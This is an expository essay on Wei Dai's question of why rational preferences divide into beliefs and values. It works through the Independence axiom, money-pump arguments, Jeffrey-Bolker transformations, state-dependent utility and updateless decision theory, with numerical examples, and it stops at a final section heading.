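# Wei Dai's "Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?" and the split between probability and utility

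## What Wei Dai asked in 2009

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Decision theorists usually describe the agent's beliefs and values separately. They write its beliefs as probabilities and its values as utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome would be. Most people make the same division in daily life without thinking about it. They treat the chance of rain as a question with a right answer, and how much they mind getting wet as a matter of taste.

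Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, a forerunner of bitcoin. He also writes on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In a short post there, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), he asked why rational preferences should be separable into beliefs and values. GreaterWrong (2009), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the post to 20 October 2009 and shows 156 comments, which contain a good part of the argument.

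Wei Dai thought the question mattered because people think a belief can be wrong in a way that a value cannot. His example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Such an AI would correct people's beliefs but treat their values with far more respect, so how it treated them would depend heavily on where the line between beliefs and values falls.

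### Expected utility and the two questions

Wei Dai restated his question in terms of expected utility theory because the theory is simple and well studied, and its two ingredients, probabilities and utilities, correspond roughly to beliefs and values. The expected utility of an option is its average utility across possible worlds, weighted by the probability of each world. A possible world is one complete way things might turn out.

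Suppose a woman gives rain a probability of 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance, so it has utility 6 for her if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. Going without has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utility of carrying the umbrella is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and that of going without is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so she takes the umbrella.

The next day she leaves it at home. Perhaps she now puts the chance of rain at 0.2, which makes the two figures 7.6 and 8.0. Or perhaps she minds a soaking less than she did and rates it 2 instead of 0, which makes them 7.4 and 7.6. She acts the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell from this choice alone whether her beliefs or her values changed. Her other choices, such as bets on the weather, might help.

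Wei Dai asked two questions about this scheme. First, why do human preferences have roughly this mathematical structure, with a separate value for each possible world and then a weighted average? Second, given the structure, why do people represent it as beliefs plus values? A representation is a pair of functions, such as a probability and a utility function, that reproduces a given preference ordering, and one ordering can have many representations. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had already pointed out that a pair of probability functions can also represent the ordering, and that one can mix the two until neither is recognisably "the beliefs". Most of the 2009 post concerns the first question, and that discussion depends almost entirely on a single axiom.

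### Independence

Theorists have derived expected utility from several sets of axioms, and Wei Dai observed that all of them include some form of Independence, the axiom that what you prefer to happen in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. In his version, A and B are things that might happen in one world, and C and D are things that might happen in another. If you prefer A&C to B&C, you must also prefer A&D to B&D.

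In the comments he gave the letters a meaning. Someone tosses a coin, and you get a piece of fruit that may depend on how it lands. A is an apple on heads, B an orange on heads, C an apple on tails and D an orange on tails. That makes four possible packages:

| Package | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A&C | apple | apple |
| A&D | apple | orange |
| B&C | orange | apple |
| B&D | orange | orange |

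Now take someone who breaks the rule. She prefers A&C to B&C, but B&D to A&D. In other words, she wants the fruit on heads to match whatever she would have had on tails. Let p be the probability of heads, strictly between 0 and 1, and let u be her utility function. If she were maximising expected utility, her first preference would mean that

p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) > p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(C).

The term for C is the same on both sides. Subtract it, divide by p, and what remains is u(A) > u(B). Her second preference would mean that

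p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(D) > p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(D),

and here the term for D drops out and leaves u(B) > u(A). No utility function can satisfy both. Choosing a different p does not help. Any score that adds a number for the heads world to a number for the tails world will fail, because the shared part always cancels.

Independence produces expected utility only together with other axioms. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book on the case for the theory, combines it with completeness (the agent can rank any two options), transitivity (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z) and continuity, which roughly excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. But Independence is the axiom that lets her value each world by itself.

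Wei Dai introduced the fruit example to contrast expected utility with updateless decision theory (UDT), his proposal that an agent choose the best overall policy from a fixed prior. He first argued that, under Independence, a person prefers either the apple or the orange and should take the preferred fruit for certain. He corrected this in the same comment. A mixed package can be best even when preferences satisfy Independence. Suppose the coin is fair, an apple is worth 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and an orange is worth 2 on heads and 3 on tails. Then getting the apple on heads and the orange on tails has an expected utility of 3, either fruit for certain has 2.5, and the opposite mixture has 2. Independence does forbid preferring both mixed packages to the certain ones.

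To reach his original conclusion, he would have needed a further assumption, most naturally that an apple is worth the same however the coin lands. Utility that varies with the state of the world, as in the figures above, is called state-dependent utility. It is compatible with Independence, but it causes problems for anyone trying to infer a person's probabilities from her choices.

One commenter offered an apparent everyday counterexample to Independence. Let A be getting a Nintendo, B getting a PlayStation, C getting a Nintendo game and D getting a PlayStation game. Almost anyone would prefer A&C to B&C and B&D to A&D. Wei Dai replied that the console and the game arrive in the same world. The example shows that you cannot give each purchase its own utility and add them up, but expected utility theory does not require this, because it assigns utilities to whole world histories. To test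 Independence, you would have to get the console if a coin lands heads and the game if it lands tails. You would then never own both, so you would have no reason to want them to match.

That is also the intuitive case for the axiom. In an earlier post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Wei Dai asked why events in other possible worlds should affect what you want in this one, "if only one possible world is actual". The same post makes an exception for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are within a world. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. The first gives you vaccine A, the second gives you vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press the third. How good it is for you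 to receive A depends on what the other one receives, and it makes sense to care about that because both of you are real. Wei Dai thought that Independence definitely fails in such cases, and he excluded them from the question in the later post.

### Does breaking Independence cost money?

Yudkowsky had argued that people who violated Independence would become money pumps, meaning a trader could take money from them over and over. The usual example is a person with circular preferences. In Gustafsson's version, a new professor holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after three swaps he has his first contract back and is $60 poorer.

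Wei Dai answered that the argument applied to agents who violate Independence and then try to maximise expected utility anyway, and it is no surprise if they behave inconsistently. He also thought that an agent must have circular preferences to be a money pump, and that preferences can violate Independence without being circular.

The second half of that is right. Gustafsson describes a person who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now she may end up with nothing either way. Her preferences are not circular, but they violate Independence. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added before each option, so Independence requires her to rank both pairs the same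 way.

Gustafsson shows how she can still lose money, using a scheme that can be put in terms of a die. She holds a ticket that pays nothing if the die lands on five or six and otherwise gives her a coin toss for $3 million, so she has a one-in-three chance of winning. Before the roll, a trader offers to leave her with this gamble and make no further offers, for a small fee. If she refuses and the die lands between one and four, the trader will offer her a sure $1 million in place of the coin toss. She knows she would accept, so refusing now amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If the fee is small enough, she likes that less than her ticket minus the fee. She therefore pays, although she could have kept the same gamble for free by turning down both offers.

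This meets Gustafsson's definition of a money pump, in which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free, though she knew the whole set-up in advance. He gives a longer version, with two chance events and an added principle about dominance, for the pattern in Wei Dai's A, B, C, D form. The agent never has to calculate an expected utility, so Wei Dai's first answer does not help either. Wei Dai's second answer holds for plain swaps. Each swap moves the holder up her own ranking, so if the ranking has no circle, swaps alone cannot return her to her original holding with less money. The answer fails once the die is involved, because the die changes what she holds without a trade, though she loses the fee only once.

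The scheme depends on how she chooses at the second step. A later LessWrong essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, explains the condition using a theorem Peter Hammond published in 1988. An agent is dynamically consistent if she carries out the plans she makes. She is a consequentialist, in the decision theorist's sense, if at each point she looks only at what is still possible. Hammond proved that an agent who is both must satisfy Independence. In later work he linked the axiom to planning that avoids regrettable consequences, where each implies the other given some companion conditions.

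An agent could therefore give up consequentialism and keep her plans. Edward McClennen, who examined Hammond's principle in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), called this resolute choice. A resolute holder of the ticket refuses to pay the fee, refuses the million when it comes, and takes her coin toss, so nobody gets any money out of her. Foresight without resolve is not enough, because people who predict their own later choices, like the woman with the die, can still end up paying for what they could have had free. *On The Independence Axiom* at first claimed that foresight was enough, but it now includes a correction, added after Elliott Thornley pointed out this problem.

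Gustafsson thinks resolute choice is irrational. Once the die has landed, the resolute chooser prefers the sure million, all things considered, and the plan no longer serves anything she wants. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, she avoids the problem by abandoning the preferences whose rationality was in question, which rather concedes the point. I think the first objection is weaker, because it relies on the forward-looking principle that the resolute chooser rejects.

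The threat of exploitation therefore gives someone who decides afresh at every step a reason to accept Independence, and Wei Dai's reply does not answer this argument. But the argument is about what a rational agent ought to prefer, and he had asked why human preferences actually look this way. The threat would explain that only if it had shaped those preferences.

### Is Independence a product of ignorance?

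Wei Dai claimed only that human preferences satisfy Independence "at least approximately", and even that is open to doubt. The best-known evidence against it is the Allais paradox, which Gustafsson also discusses. In this example, people choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of a hundred tickets is drawn. One option pays $1 million on every ticket. The other pays $5 million on ten tickets, $1 million on eighty-nine and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure million. If the eighty-nine tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between $1 million on eleven tickets and $5 million on ten, and many of the same people switch to the $5 million. The switch violates Independence because the change affected both options equally. A commenter, SilasBarta, went further and denied that ordinary people separate beliefs from values with any precision.

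Nesov did not expect Independence to hold strictly anywhere. In a comment on the earlier post, he had called it an approximation, "adequate for our low-intelligence times". In the 2009 thread he suggested that the approximation arises because people cannot see or evaluate every consequence of what they do. For example, nobody has a preference about the exact arrangement of the air molecules in a room, so everybody treats those arrangements as interchangeable. When people care about two events but have no view on how they interact, they model the events as independent.

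Wei Dai replied that limited information does not produce Independence. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks patternless. Ranking all the possible packages with one would produce preferences that contain very little information, because the program is short, but that also show little Independence. Preferences picked at random are unlikely to have this structure, which Wei Dai wanted to explain. The four fruit packages have 24 possible strict rankings, and 8 of them satisfy Independence, or one in three. With three possible worlds and two fruits, there are eight packages and 40,320 strict rankings, of which only 96 satisfy it, or one in 420.

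Nesov answered that even the pseudorandom preferences would not distinguish between arrangements of air molecules, so they would retain some Independence. Wei Dai said he no longer followed, and asked whether it would be irrational to pay for the coin-dependent box if the universe ended as soon as you had eaten the fruit, leaving no further consequences to be ignorant of. Nesov's account explains why people ignore details they know nothing about. It is much less helpful in explaining the choice between the apple and the orange, where a person sees both outcomes clearly, cares about both, and still does not let the fruit she would have had on tails affect what she wants on heads.

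The post ends by raising the possibility that the division between beliefs and values is an accidental by-product of human evolution, perhaps of the particular environment people adapted to, and that other rational minds might lack it. Wei Dai thought that nobody yet understood the matter well enough to say that this was false, or why, though he did not claim that it was true "or even likely".

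## The view that the split is a choice of representation

If the division between beliefs and values is an accident, there should be other ways to divide up the same preferences. Nesov published one earlier in 2009, a pair of probability functions that he got by rearranging the formula for expected utility.

### Nesov's two measures

Nesov worked with events. An event is a set of possible worlds, such as all the worlds in which it rains. An action is an event too, because it picks out the worlds in which you take it. Let p(x) be the probability of world x and u(x) its utility. For the expected utility of event A, you average over the worlds in A alone:

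EU(A) = Σ p(x)u(x) / Σ p(x), where both sums run over the worlds in A.

Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no preference. If there are finitely many worlds, you can therefore make every utility positive and scale them so that p(x)u(x) adds up to 1 over all the worlds. Now let q(x) = p(x)u(x). These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so mathematically they are probabilities as well. If P(A) and Q(A) are the totals of p and q over the worlds in A, then

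EU(A) = Q(A)/P(A).

Nesov called Q "shouldness". Take a man who may go to the coast or stay at home, with sun and rain equally likely either way:

| World | p | u | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| coast, sun | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| coast, rain | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| home, sun | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| home, rain | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The coast scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and home scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so he goes to the coast. The probabilities he gives his own actions don't affect the decision, because each score is an average within one action. If he learns something about the weather, he can update P and Q by the same rule and compare the new ratios.

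The two measures can also be mixed. Let

p′ = αp + (1 − α)q and q′ = βp + (1 − β)q.

If an event scored r before, it now scores (β + (1 − β)r)/(α + (1 − α)r). The new score rises with r exactly when α(1 − β) − β(1 − α) is positive, which simplifies to α > β. So the new pair ranks events the same way as the old one whenever α exceeds β and p′ and q′ stay positive in every world. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the coast scores 1.12 and home 0.88.

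Nesov printed different coefficients, p′ = αp + (1 − β)q and q′ = βq + (1 − α)p, again with the condition α > β. For those coefficients the condition should be α + β > 1, because the ranking survives only if the determinant, α + β − 1, is positive. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, which meet his condition, the coast now scores 0.77 and home 0.88, so the man stays at home. The result still holds with the coefficients given first.

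You can even swap the two measures. If you use q as the probability and −1/u as the utility, the expected utility of A becomes −P(A)/Q(A), which ranks events as before. Nesov concluded that P is not inherently "epistemic", or concerned with knowledge.

### What Jeffrey and Bolker had already shown

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker had reached this idea more than forty years earlier. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey assigned both probabilities and utilities to propositions, which one can treat as events. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), Bolker stated conditions under which preferences have such a representation, and how far the preferences determine it. According to *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019), the logician Kurt Gödel suggested to Jeffrey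 how the different representations are related.

Let V(A) be the expected utility of event A. The general transformation is

P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d) and V′(A) = (aV(A) + b)/(cV(A) + d).

The ranking stays the same if ad − bc is positive. Probabilities stay positive if cV(A) + d is positive for every event A, and they add up to 1 if cV + d equals 1 for the event that contains all the worlds. Nesov's mixture is the case a = 1 − β, b = β, c = 1 − α and d = α. When c is 0, the only freedom left is the familiar one to shift and stretch the utility scale.

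The axioms help explain where this freedom comes from. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) sets them out for economists. Under the averaging axiom, if A and B cannot both happen, "A or B" ranks somewhere between them. This is much weaker than Independence, which the theory does not need, so Wei Dai was too sweeping in saying that every derivation includes some form of Independence. The impartiality axiom lets us compare probabilities. Suppose you like A and B equally and C less. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" is better news than "B or C", because C makes up less of it. The axiom guarantees that the comparison gives the same result whichever C you use.

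But this test only works on events you like equally. It can't measure how probable good events are compared with bad ones, which is what the transformation changes. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of two events with the same V by the same factor.

Samet and Schmeidler give the example of Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the editors reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. Suppose she gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, with utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Samet and Schmeidler work out for a three-outcome case that probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 produce the same ranking of events. With either set of numbers, for example, she is indifferent between "revision" and "accepted or rejected". With the second set, she is more optimistic but also more easily satisfied by a revision. Under the general formula, her probability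 of acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3, while that of a revision stays at 1/3.

The freedom disappears if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. If c is positive, cV + d is negative for any bad enough event, and if c is negative, it is negative for any good enough one. Since probabilities can't be negative, c must be 0 and P is unique. A limit on just one side restores the freedom. Bolker describes the same division geometrically in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. P is unique if its multiples are the only weighted sums of P and Q that are positive for every event. Otherwise, the fractional transformations are possible. In *The Logic of Decision* (1998), his notes for a talk named after Jeffrey's book, Bolker called the two cases "classic" and "weird" uniqueness.

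### Two paths and a strange correlation

Abram Demski, another LessWrong writer, later published a way of drawing this that he credited entirely to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow whose horizontal length is P and whose height is P times V, so its slope is V and better events have steeper arrows. To combine two events that can't both happen, you join their arrows end to end. Rotating the picture changes the P and V of every arrow but keeps the order of the slopes, as long as no arrow swings past the vertical. Demski called this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

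In his example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and does not know which of two worlds she is in. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The four combinations are equally likely. Demski turned the picture by 30 degrees, but the arithmetic is easier with c = 0.5, d = 1, a = 1 and b = 0, which slants the picture instead:

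| Path and world | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| right, L-world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| right, R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| left, R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |

Before the change, going left was worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.222 and −0.286, so she still goes left. But her path used to be independent of which world she was in, and now it seems to be evidence about it. L-world has a probability of 0.667 if she goes left and 0.286 if she goes right. Demski's own rotation was in the opposite direction and made going left evidence for R-world.

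This is hard to accept, because the traveller presumably thinks that her path has nothing to do with which world she is in, and P′ implies that it does. Demski granted that the result was counterintuitive but correctly held that it follows from the axioms. The axioms, however, cover only her preferences between events. If she also has a view about which events are equally probable, that view rules out P′. In the discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an essay comparing Jeffrey's approach with its main rival, one reply notes that adding such judgments of comparative probability makes P unique. Adding more preferences can also make it unique. The main theorem of *A unified Bayesian decision theory* derives unique probabilities from preferences between conditional prospects, which are prospects that depend on some condition being true.

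The equivalence also depends on how she chooses. Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it would bring about and ignore what it is merely evidence for. Someone who reasoned that way with P′ and V′ could choose differently from before. Broome thought causal objections might well succeed against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of how to value prospects.

### Utility that depends on the state

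The rival approach, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, allows another way to change probabilities and utilities without changing behaviour. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage separated what the agent does from the state of the world. An act is a rule that gives an outcome for every state, and its value is its expected utility. If you multiply a state's probability by k and divide all the utilities in that state by k, their product stays the same, and so does the value of every act.

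In the umbrella example, we can double the woman's probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 and halve the rainy utilities from 6 and 0 to 3 and 0. The probability of dry weather falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so we multiply the dry utilities by 7/4, which turns 8 and 10 into 14 and 17.5. Carrying the umbrella is still worth 7.4 and going without it 7.0, and any other plan she might make for the two kinds of weather also keeps its value. Her preferences among these plans therefore don't show whether she thinks rain is unlikely, or thinks it is likely and cares less about what happens to her on wet days.

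Rescaling probabilities and utilities state by state lets you pick any positive probabilities you like, but it does not preserve Jeffrey's ranking of events. If you double the weight of L-world in the two-path case and halve its utilities, left still beats right. But reaching the golden city, which was twice as good as reaching the village, is now only equally good. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation allows much less freedom because it has to preserve the comparison between every pair of events.

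Savage got unique probabilities by assuming that utility does not depend on the state. Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this assumption is only a convention. It does not follow from Savage's axioms, and no choice could refute it, because rescaling the probabilities and utilities together leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Even if a person has definite probabilities in her head and obeys all the axioms, her choices can't show that Savage's method has found them.

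It can matter which pair of probabilities and utilities is the true one. Karni mentions insurance where the client's own care affects the risk. An insurer who ascribes the wrong pair to her may describe her present preferences correctly but mispredict them after new information arrives. The insurer may then offer a policy that she will accept but that gives her the wrong incentives. Karni proposes observing a wider range of choices, including actions that change how likely the effects are. He looks for bets whose payoffs exactly offset how good or bad the effects are in themselves. Under his axioms, choices reveal these bets, and the probabilities become unique.

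Samet and Schmeidler also restore uniqueness by adding comparisons. They let the act vary, so that different outcomes go with the same states, and require judgments of likelihood to stay the same throughout. Only one pair of probability and utility functions then fits all the rankings, apart from the scale of utility. Savage's approach requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that could never happen, such as Broome's example of a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it doesn't require anyone to rank such things, but his probabilities are less definite as a result.

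### How traders use the same freedom

Finance routinely uses altered probabilities. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and ignore interest. A contract that pays $1 in a slump costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 in a boom costs 40 cents, because people value an extra dollar more when they are poor. A share that will be worth $100 in a boom and $50 in a slump has an average payoff of $75, but it must cost $40 + $30 = $70, because you could buy the same payoffs with the contracts for that amount.

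You can describe the $70 price by keeping the even odds and counting a dollar as worth 1.2 in a slump and 0.8 in a boom, or by counting every dollar equally and using probabilities of 0.6 for a slump and 0.4 for a boom. Economists call 0.6 and 0.4 risk-neutral probabilities. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (Chen and Kay, 2026) explains that these are state prices scaled to add up to 1, and that they need not match how often each state occurs. For an individual, the two descriptions agree only about trades too small to change how much an extra dollar is worth in each state.

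Risk-neutral probabilities show that a quantity can obey all the laws of probability, and be useful to people every day, while depending heavily on people's values. But the comparison has limits, because analysts still use ordinary probabilities, which they call the physical measure, to describe how prices actually behave. The contracts in this example would also probably have different prices if the ordinary probabilities were different.

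### Rescaling that goes wrong

Some trade-offs between probability and utility can cause problems. A commenter under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* imagined an agent that likes bananas twice as much as apples and must choose between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. The agent is indifferent, and it would still be indifferent if it believed the chance was 20% and liked bananas five times as much as apples. The commenter suggested that the agent might as well change its belief and preference to these, but added that doing so could cause inconsistencies elsewhere.

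Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and a banana that it gets only if a draw succeeds. We can describe the agent as giving the draw a 50% chance of success and valuing a banana at two apples. Changing these to 20% and five apples preserves that indifference, but it changes what the agent chooses when the banana is offered if the draw fails instead. Under the first description, the new offer is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 apple, and the agent is still indifferent. Under the second, it is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 apples, so the agent prefers it to an apple. The change fails to preserve the agent's choices because it raises the utility of bananas whether the draw succeeds or fails, and leaves the utility of apples the same.

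A careful version rescales all the utilities in a state when it changes that state's probability. If the chance that the draw succeeds falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it multiplies all utilities in that case by 2.5, so a banana is worth 5 and an apple 2.5. It divides the utilities in the case where the draw fails by 1.6, so a banana is worth 1.25 and an apple 0.625. The apple for certain is then worth 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. A banana only if the draw succeeds is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and a banana only if it fails is worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the agent is still indifferent between all three.

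### Is it only a trick?

Nesov himself showed that preferences between events limit which probabilities you can choose. Suppose three worlds a, b and c are equally probable, and you prefer a to b and b to c. Then you must prefer "a or c" to "b or c", since both are even mixtures and a is better than b. Someone who ranks the worlds the same way but prefers "b or c" needs other probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0, "a or c" is then worth 0.75 and "b or c" about 1.33. Nesov summed this up as "No simple morality, no simple probability." He took it as a reason to think that nobody can settle the right prior without considering values.

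The Jeffrey-Bolker transformations preserve the preference order and also turn a probability and an expected utility into another probability and expected utility. Cubing every V would preserve the order too, but the cubes would not generally be averages under any probability function. The result is therefore stronger than the mathematical trick some readers of Demski's account suspected, which was to write any score as a ratio, call the denominator "probability", and find that other ratios give the same order. Demski also thought that comparing events was closer to how people think, since hardly anyone can compare complete descriptions of the world.

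The sceptics are right that a representation does not settle what is most basic. A commenter on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* pointed out that one can derive probabilities from preferences, expected utilities from probabilities and preferences, and preferences from expected utilities, which is circular. This undermines both the claim that beliefs are nothing more than a feature of preferences and any attempt to use the theorems to show that beliefs come first.

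The physicist E. T. Jaynes avoided the circle by deriving the laws of probability from conditions that coherent beliefs ought to meet, without appealing to preferences. He also noticed that probability and utility have equal standing within decision theory, but he put probability first. His derivation alone is not enough to choose between P and P′, because both obey the laws of probability. To reject P′, the traveller also needs either a rule for choosing priors or a particular belief, such as that her path is independent of the world she is in.

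Nesov later accepted something close to this. He explained that his claim applies when a complete set of preferences is already given. For an agent that starts with only a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, he said, probability would be "much more of its own thing".

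## The view that probability measures how much we care

Wei Dai suggested two alternatives to ordinary probabilities. In August 2009 he described an agent that has preferences but no belief about which possible world is real, so it doesn't need probabilities for worlds. In December he suggested that a person's probabilities might measure how much she cares about each world, which keeps the probabilities but changes what they mean. People often confuse the two ideas.

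### An agent with no belief about which world is real

The agent comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Think of each possible world as a computer program that at some point calls on the agent for a decision. The agent has preferences about how all the programs run, taken together, and chooses whatever gives the pattern it likes best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out an improved version formally. Let E be a list with one complete history for each program, and let f be a rule that says what to do after every possible observation. The agent picks the f with the highest

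EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)U(E), where the sum runs over all possible lists E.

M(f, E) is the probability that following f would produce the histories in E. It expresses uncertainty about what the programs would compute, which is a mathematical question. The formula contains no probability that a particular program is the real world, and U assigns a value to the whole list of histories at once.

The agent also never updates. Suppose a man tosses a fair coin. On heads he asks you for $100, and on tails he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. You start with $100, he predicts reliably, and you care equally about both cases. If you would refuse, you end up with $100 either way. If you would pay, you end up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A UDT agent therefore pays, even after seeing heads. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*,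 a LessWrong reference page, agents that follow the two most common decision theories refuse at that point, although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

In a comment under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai described a choice among three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss. If an apple is worth a, an orange is worth b, and the probability of an apple is p, the opaque box is worth pa + (1 − p)b, less the penny. This average can't exceed the larger of a and b, so the opaque box is always worth less than the better free fruit. With a fair coin, an apple worth 3 and an orange worth 2, the opaque box is worth 2.5 less the penny, while the free apple is worth 3.

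With state-dependent utility, a known mixture such as "apple on heads, orange on tails" can be best. But if you think the opposite arrangement is equally likely, the opaque box still can't beat the better of the two certain fruits, because the two mixtures have the same total value, and so the same average, as the two certain fruits.

A UDT agent may rate the lists differently. It could give 4 to either list with an apple in one world and an orange in the other, 3 to apples in both, and 2 to oranges in both. It makes the same choice in both worlds, so taking the opaque box gets it one of the mixed lists, and it will pay the penny if doing so lowers the rating by less than 1. Wei Dai concluded that you can't say such an agent has a belief about which world is real. It prefers either mixed list to getting the same fruit in both worlds, which violates Independence, so no set of weights for the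 worlds can reproduce its ranking.

One commenter objected that someone who maximises expected utility can want a varied diet. That is true, because the value of an apple can depend on what they ate yesterday. But this is variety within one world, and the best way to get it is to alternate between apples and oranges, whereas Wei Dai's agent wants variety across worlds. Another commenter pointed out that randomising helps someone get variety within one world only in odd situations, such as when they can't remember their earlier choices.

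Another objection was that anyone with a penny could flip it, choose between the free boxes accordingly and keep the penny. This works if the agent wants apples in some worlds and oranges in others and doesn't mind which worlds get which. But such an agent would still differ from an expected utility maximiser, which would have no reason to flip the coin. Someone also asked whether a utility function could include what happens in the other worlds. It could, but each outcome would then be the entire list of what happens in every world, leaving no separate worlds to average over.

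Nesov thought it misleading to identify beliefs with the prior. A UDT agent's observations still affect what it does, and he counted the knowledge it gains from them as its beliefs. Wei Dai agreed that one could make this distinction, but said it looked very different from the one people make between beliefs and values.

### What the weights might mean

People do seem to give possible worlds weights. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai listed four interpretations of them that he had considered and held at one time or another, with the problems he saw in each:

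| Which worlds are real | What a probability measures | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| One | Your belief about which one it is | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and we know nothing about how that happens. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. |
| All | Your belief about which one you are in | Before you observe anything, you have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal. |
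| All, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| All | How much you care about each world | This is arbitrary too, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values. |

The weights can't all be equal if there is, say, one possible world for every whole number. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Some commenters suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range. Others replied that "evenly" depends on how you measure the range. For example, if you spread the weight over cubes with sides of up to one metre, evenly by length of side, half of it goes to cubes with sides under half a metre. If you spread it evenly by volume, those cubes get an eighth.

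Wei Dai thought that arbitrariness was the main problem with all four interpretations. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. One popular prior weights each world by the length of the shortest program that produces it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight. But the length depends on which machine is used, and it is unclear what would make one the right choice. A world that takes 10 bits on one machine, and so has a weight of 1/1,024, may take 13 bits on another and have a weight of 1/8,192.

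David Matolcsi gives a sharper example in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). On a machine with Bigfoot built into its programming language, a world with Bigfoot in the next room has a very short program. Defenders of the method reply that changing machines alters the probabilities only by a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. Matolcsi answers that he has to use the evidence he already has to decide whether to enter the room.

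Perhaps evolution supplied the missing information by building a good prior into our genes. Wei Dai replied that we can trust such a prior only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, which also has to start from a prior.

He leaned towards the caring interpretation because it accommodates arbitrariness best, though he admitted that it might just add another hard problem to those already labelled "values". He also thought it fit well with UDT. The interpretation doesn't change the arithmetic of a decision. In the umbrella example, the rainy and dry worlds are all real on this view, each contains a version of the woman, and 0.3 of her concern goes to the rainy ones.

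One commenter asked about an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads, even though he should now be nearly certain of tails. Wei Dai referred the commenter to UDT, which can answer this. If the woman looks outside and sees rain, she can still care about the dry worlds, but what she does on seeing rain changes nothing there, so those worlds add the same amount to both options. She compares 0.3 × 6 with 0.3 × 0, whereas ordinary updating would have her compare 6 with 0, and both comparisons favor taking the umbrella.

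Another commenter called the interpretation bizarre, since caring about living until tomorrow doesn't mean giving death a probability of zero. But "caring" here can refer to either a world's weight, which is how much it counts, or its utility, which is how well things go in it. Someone afraid of dying gives the worlds where she dies considerable weight and very low utility.

### Caring still needs Independence

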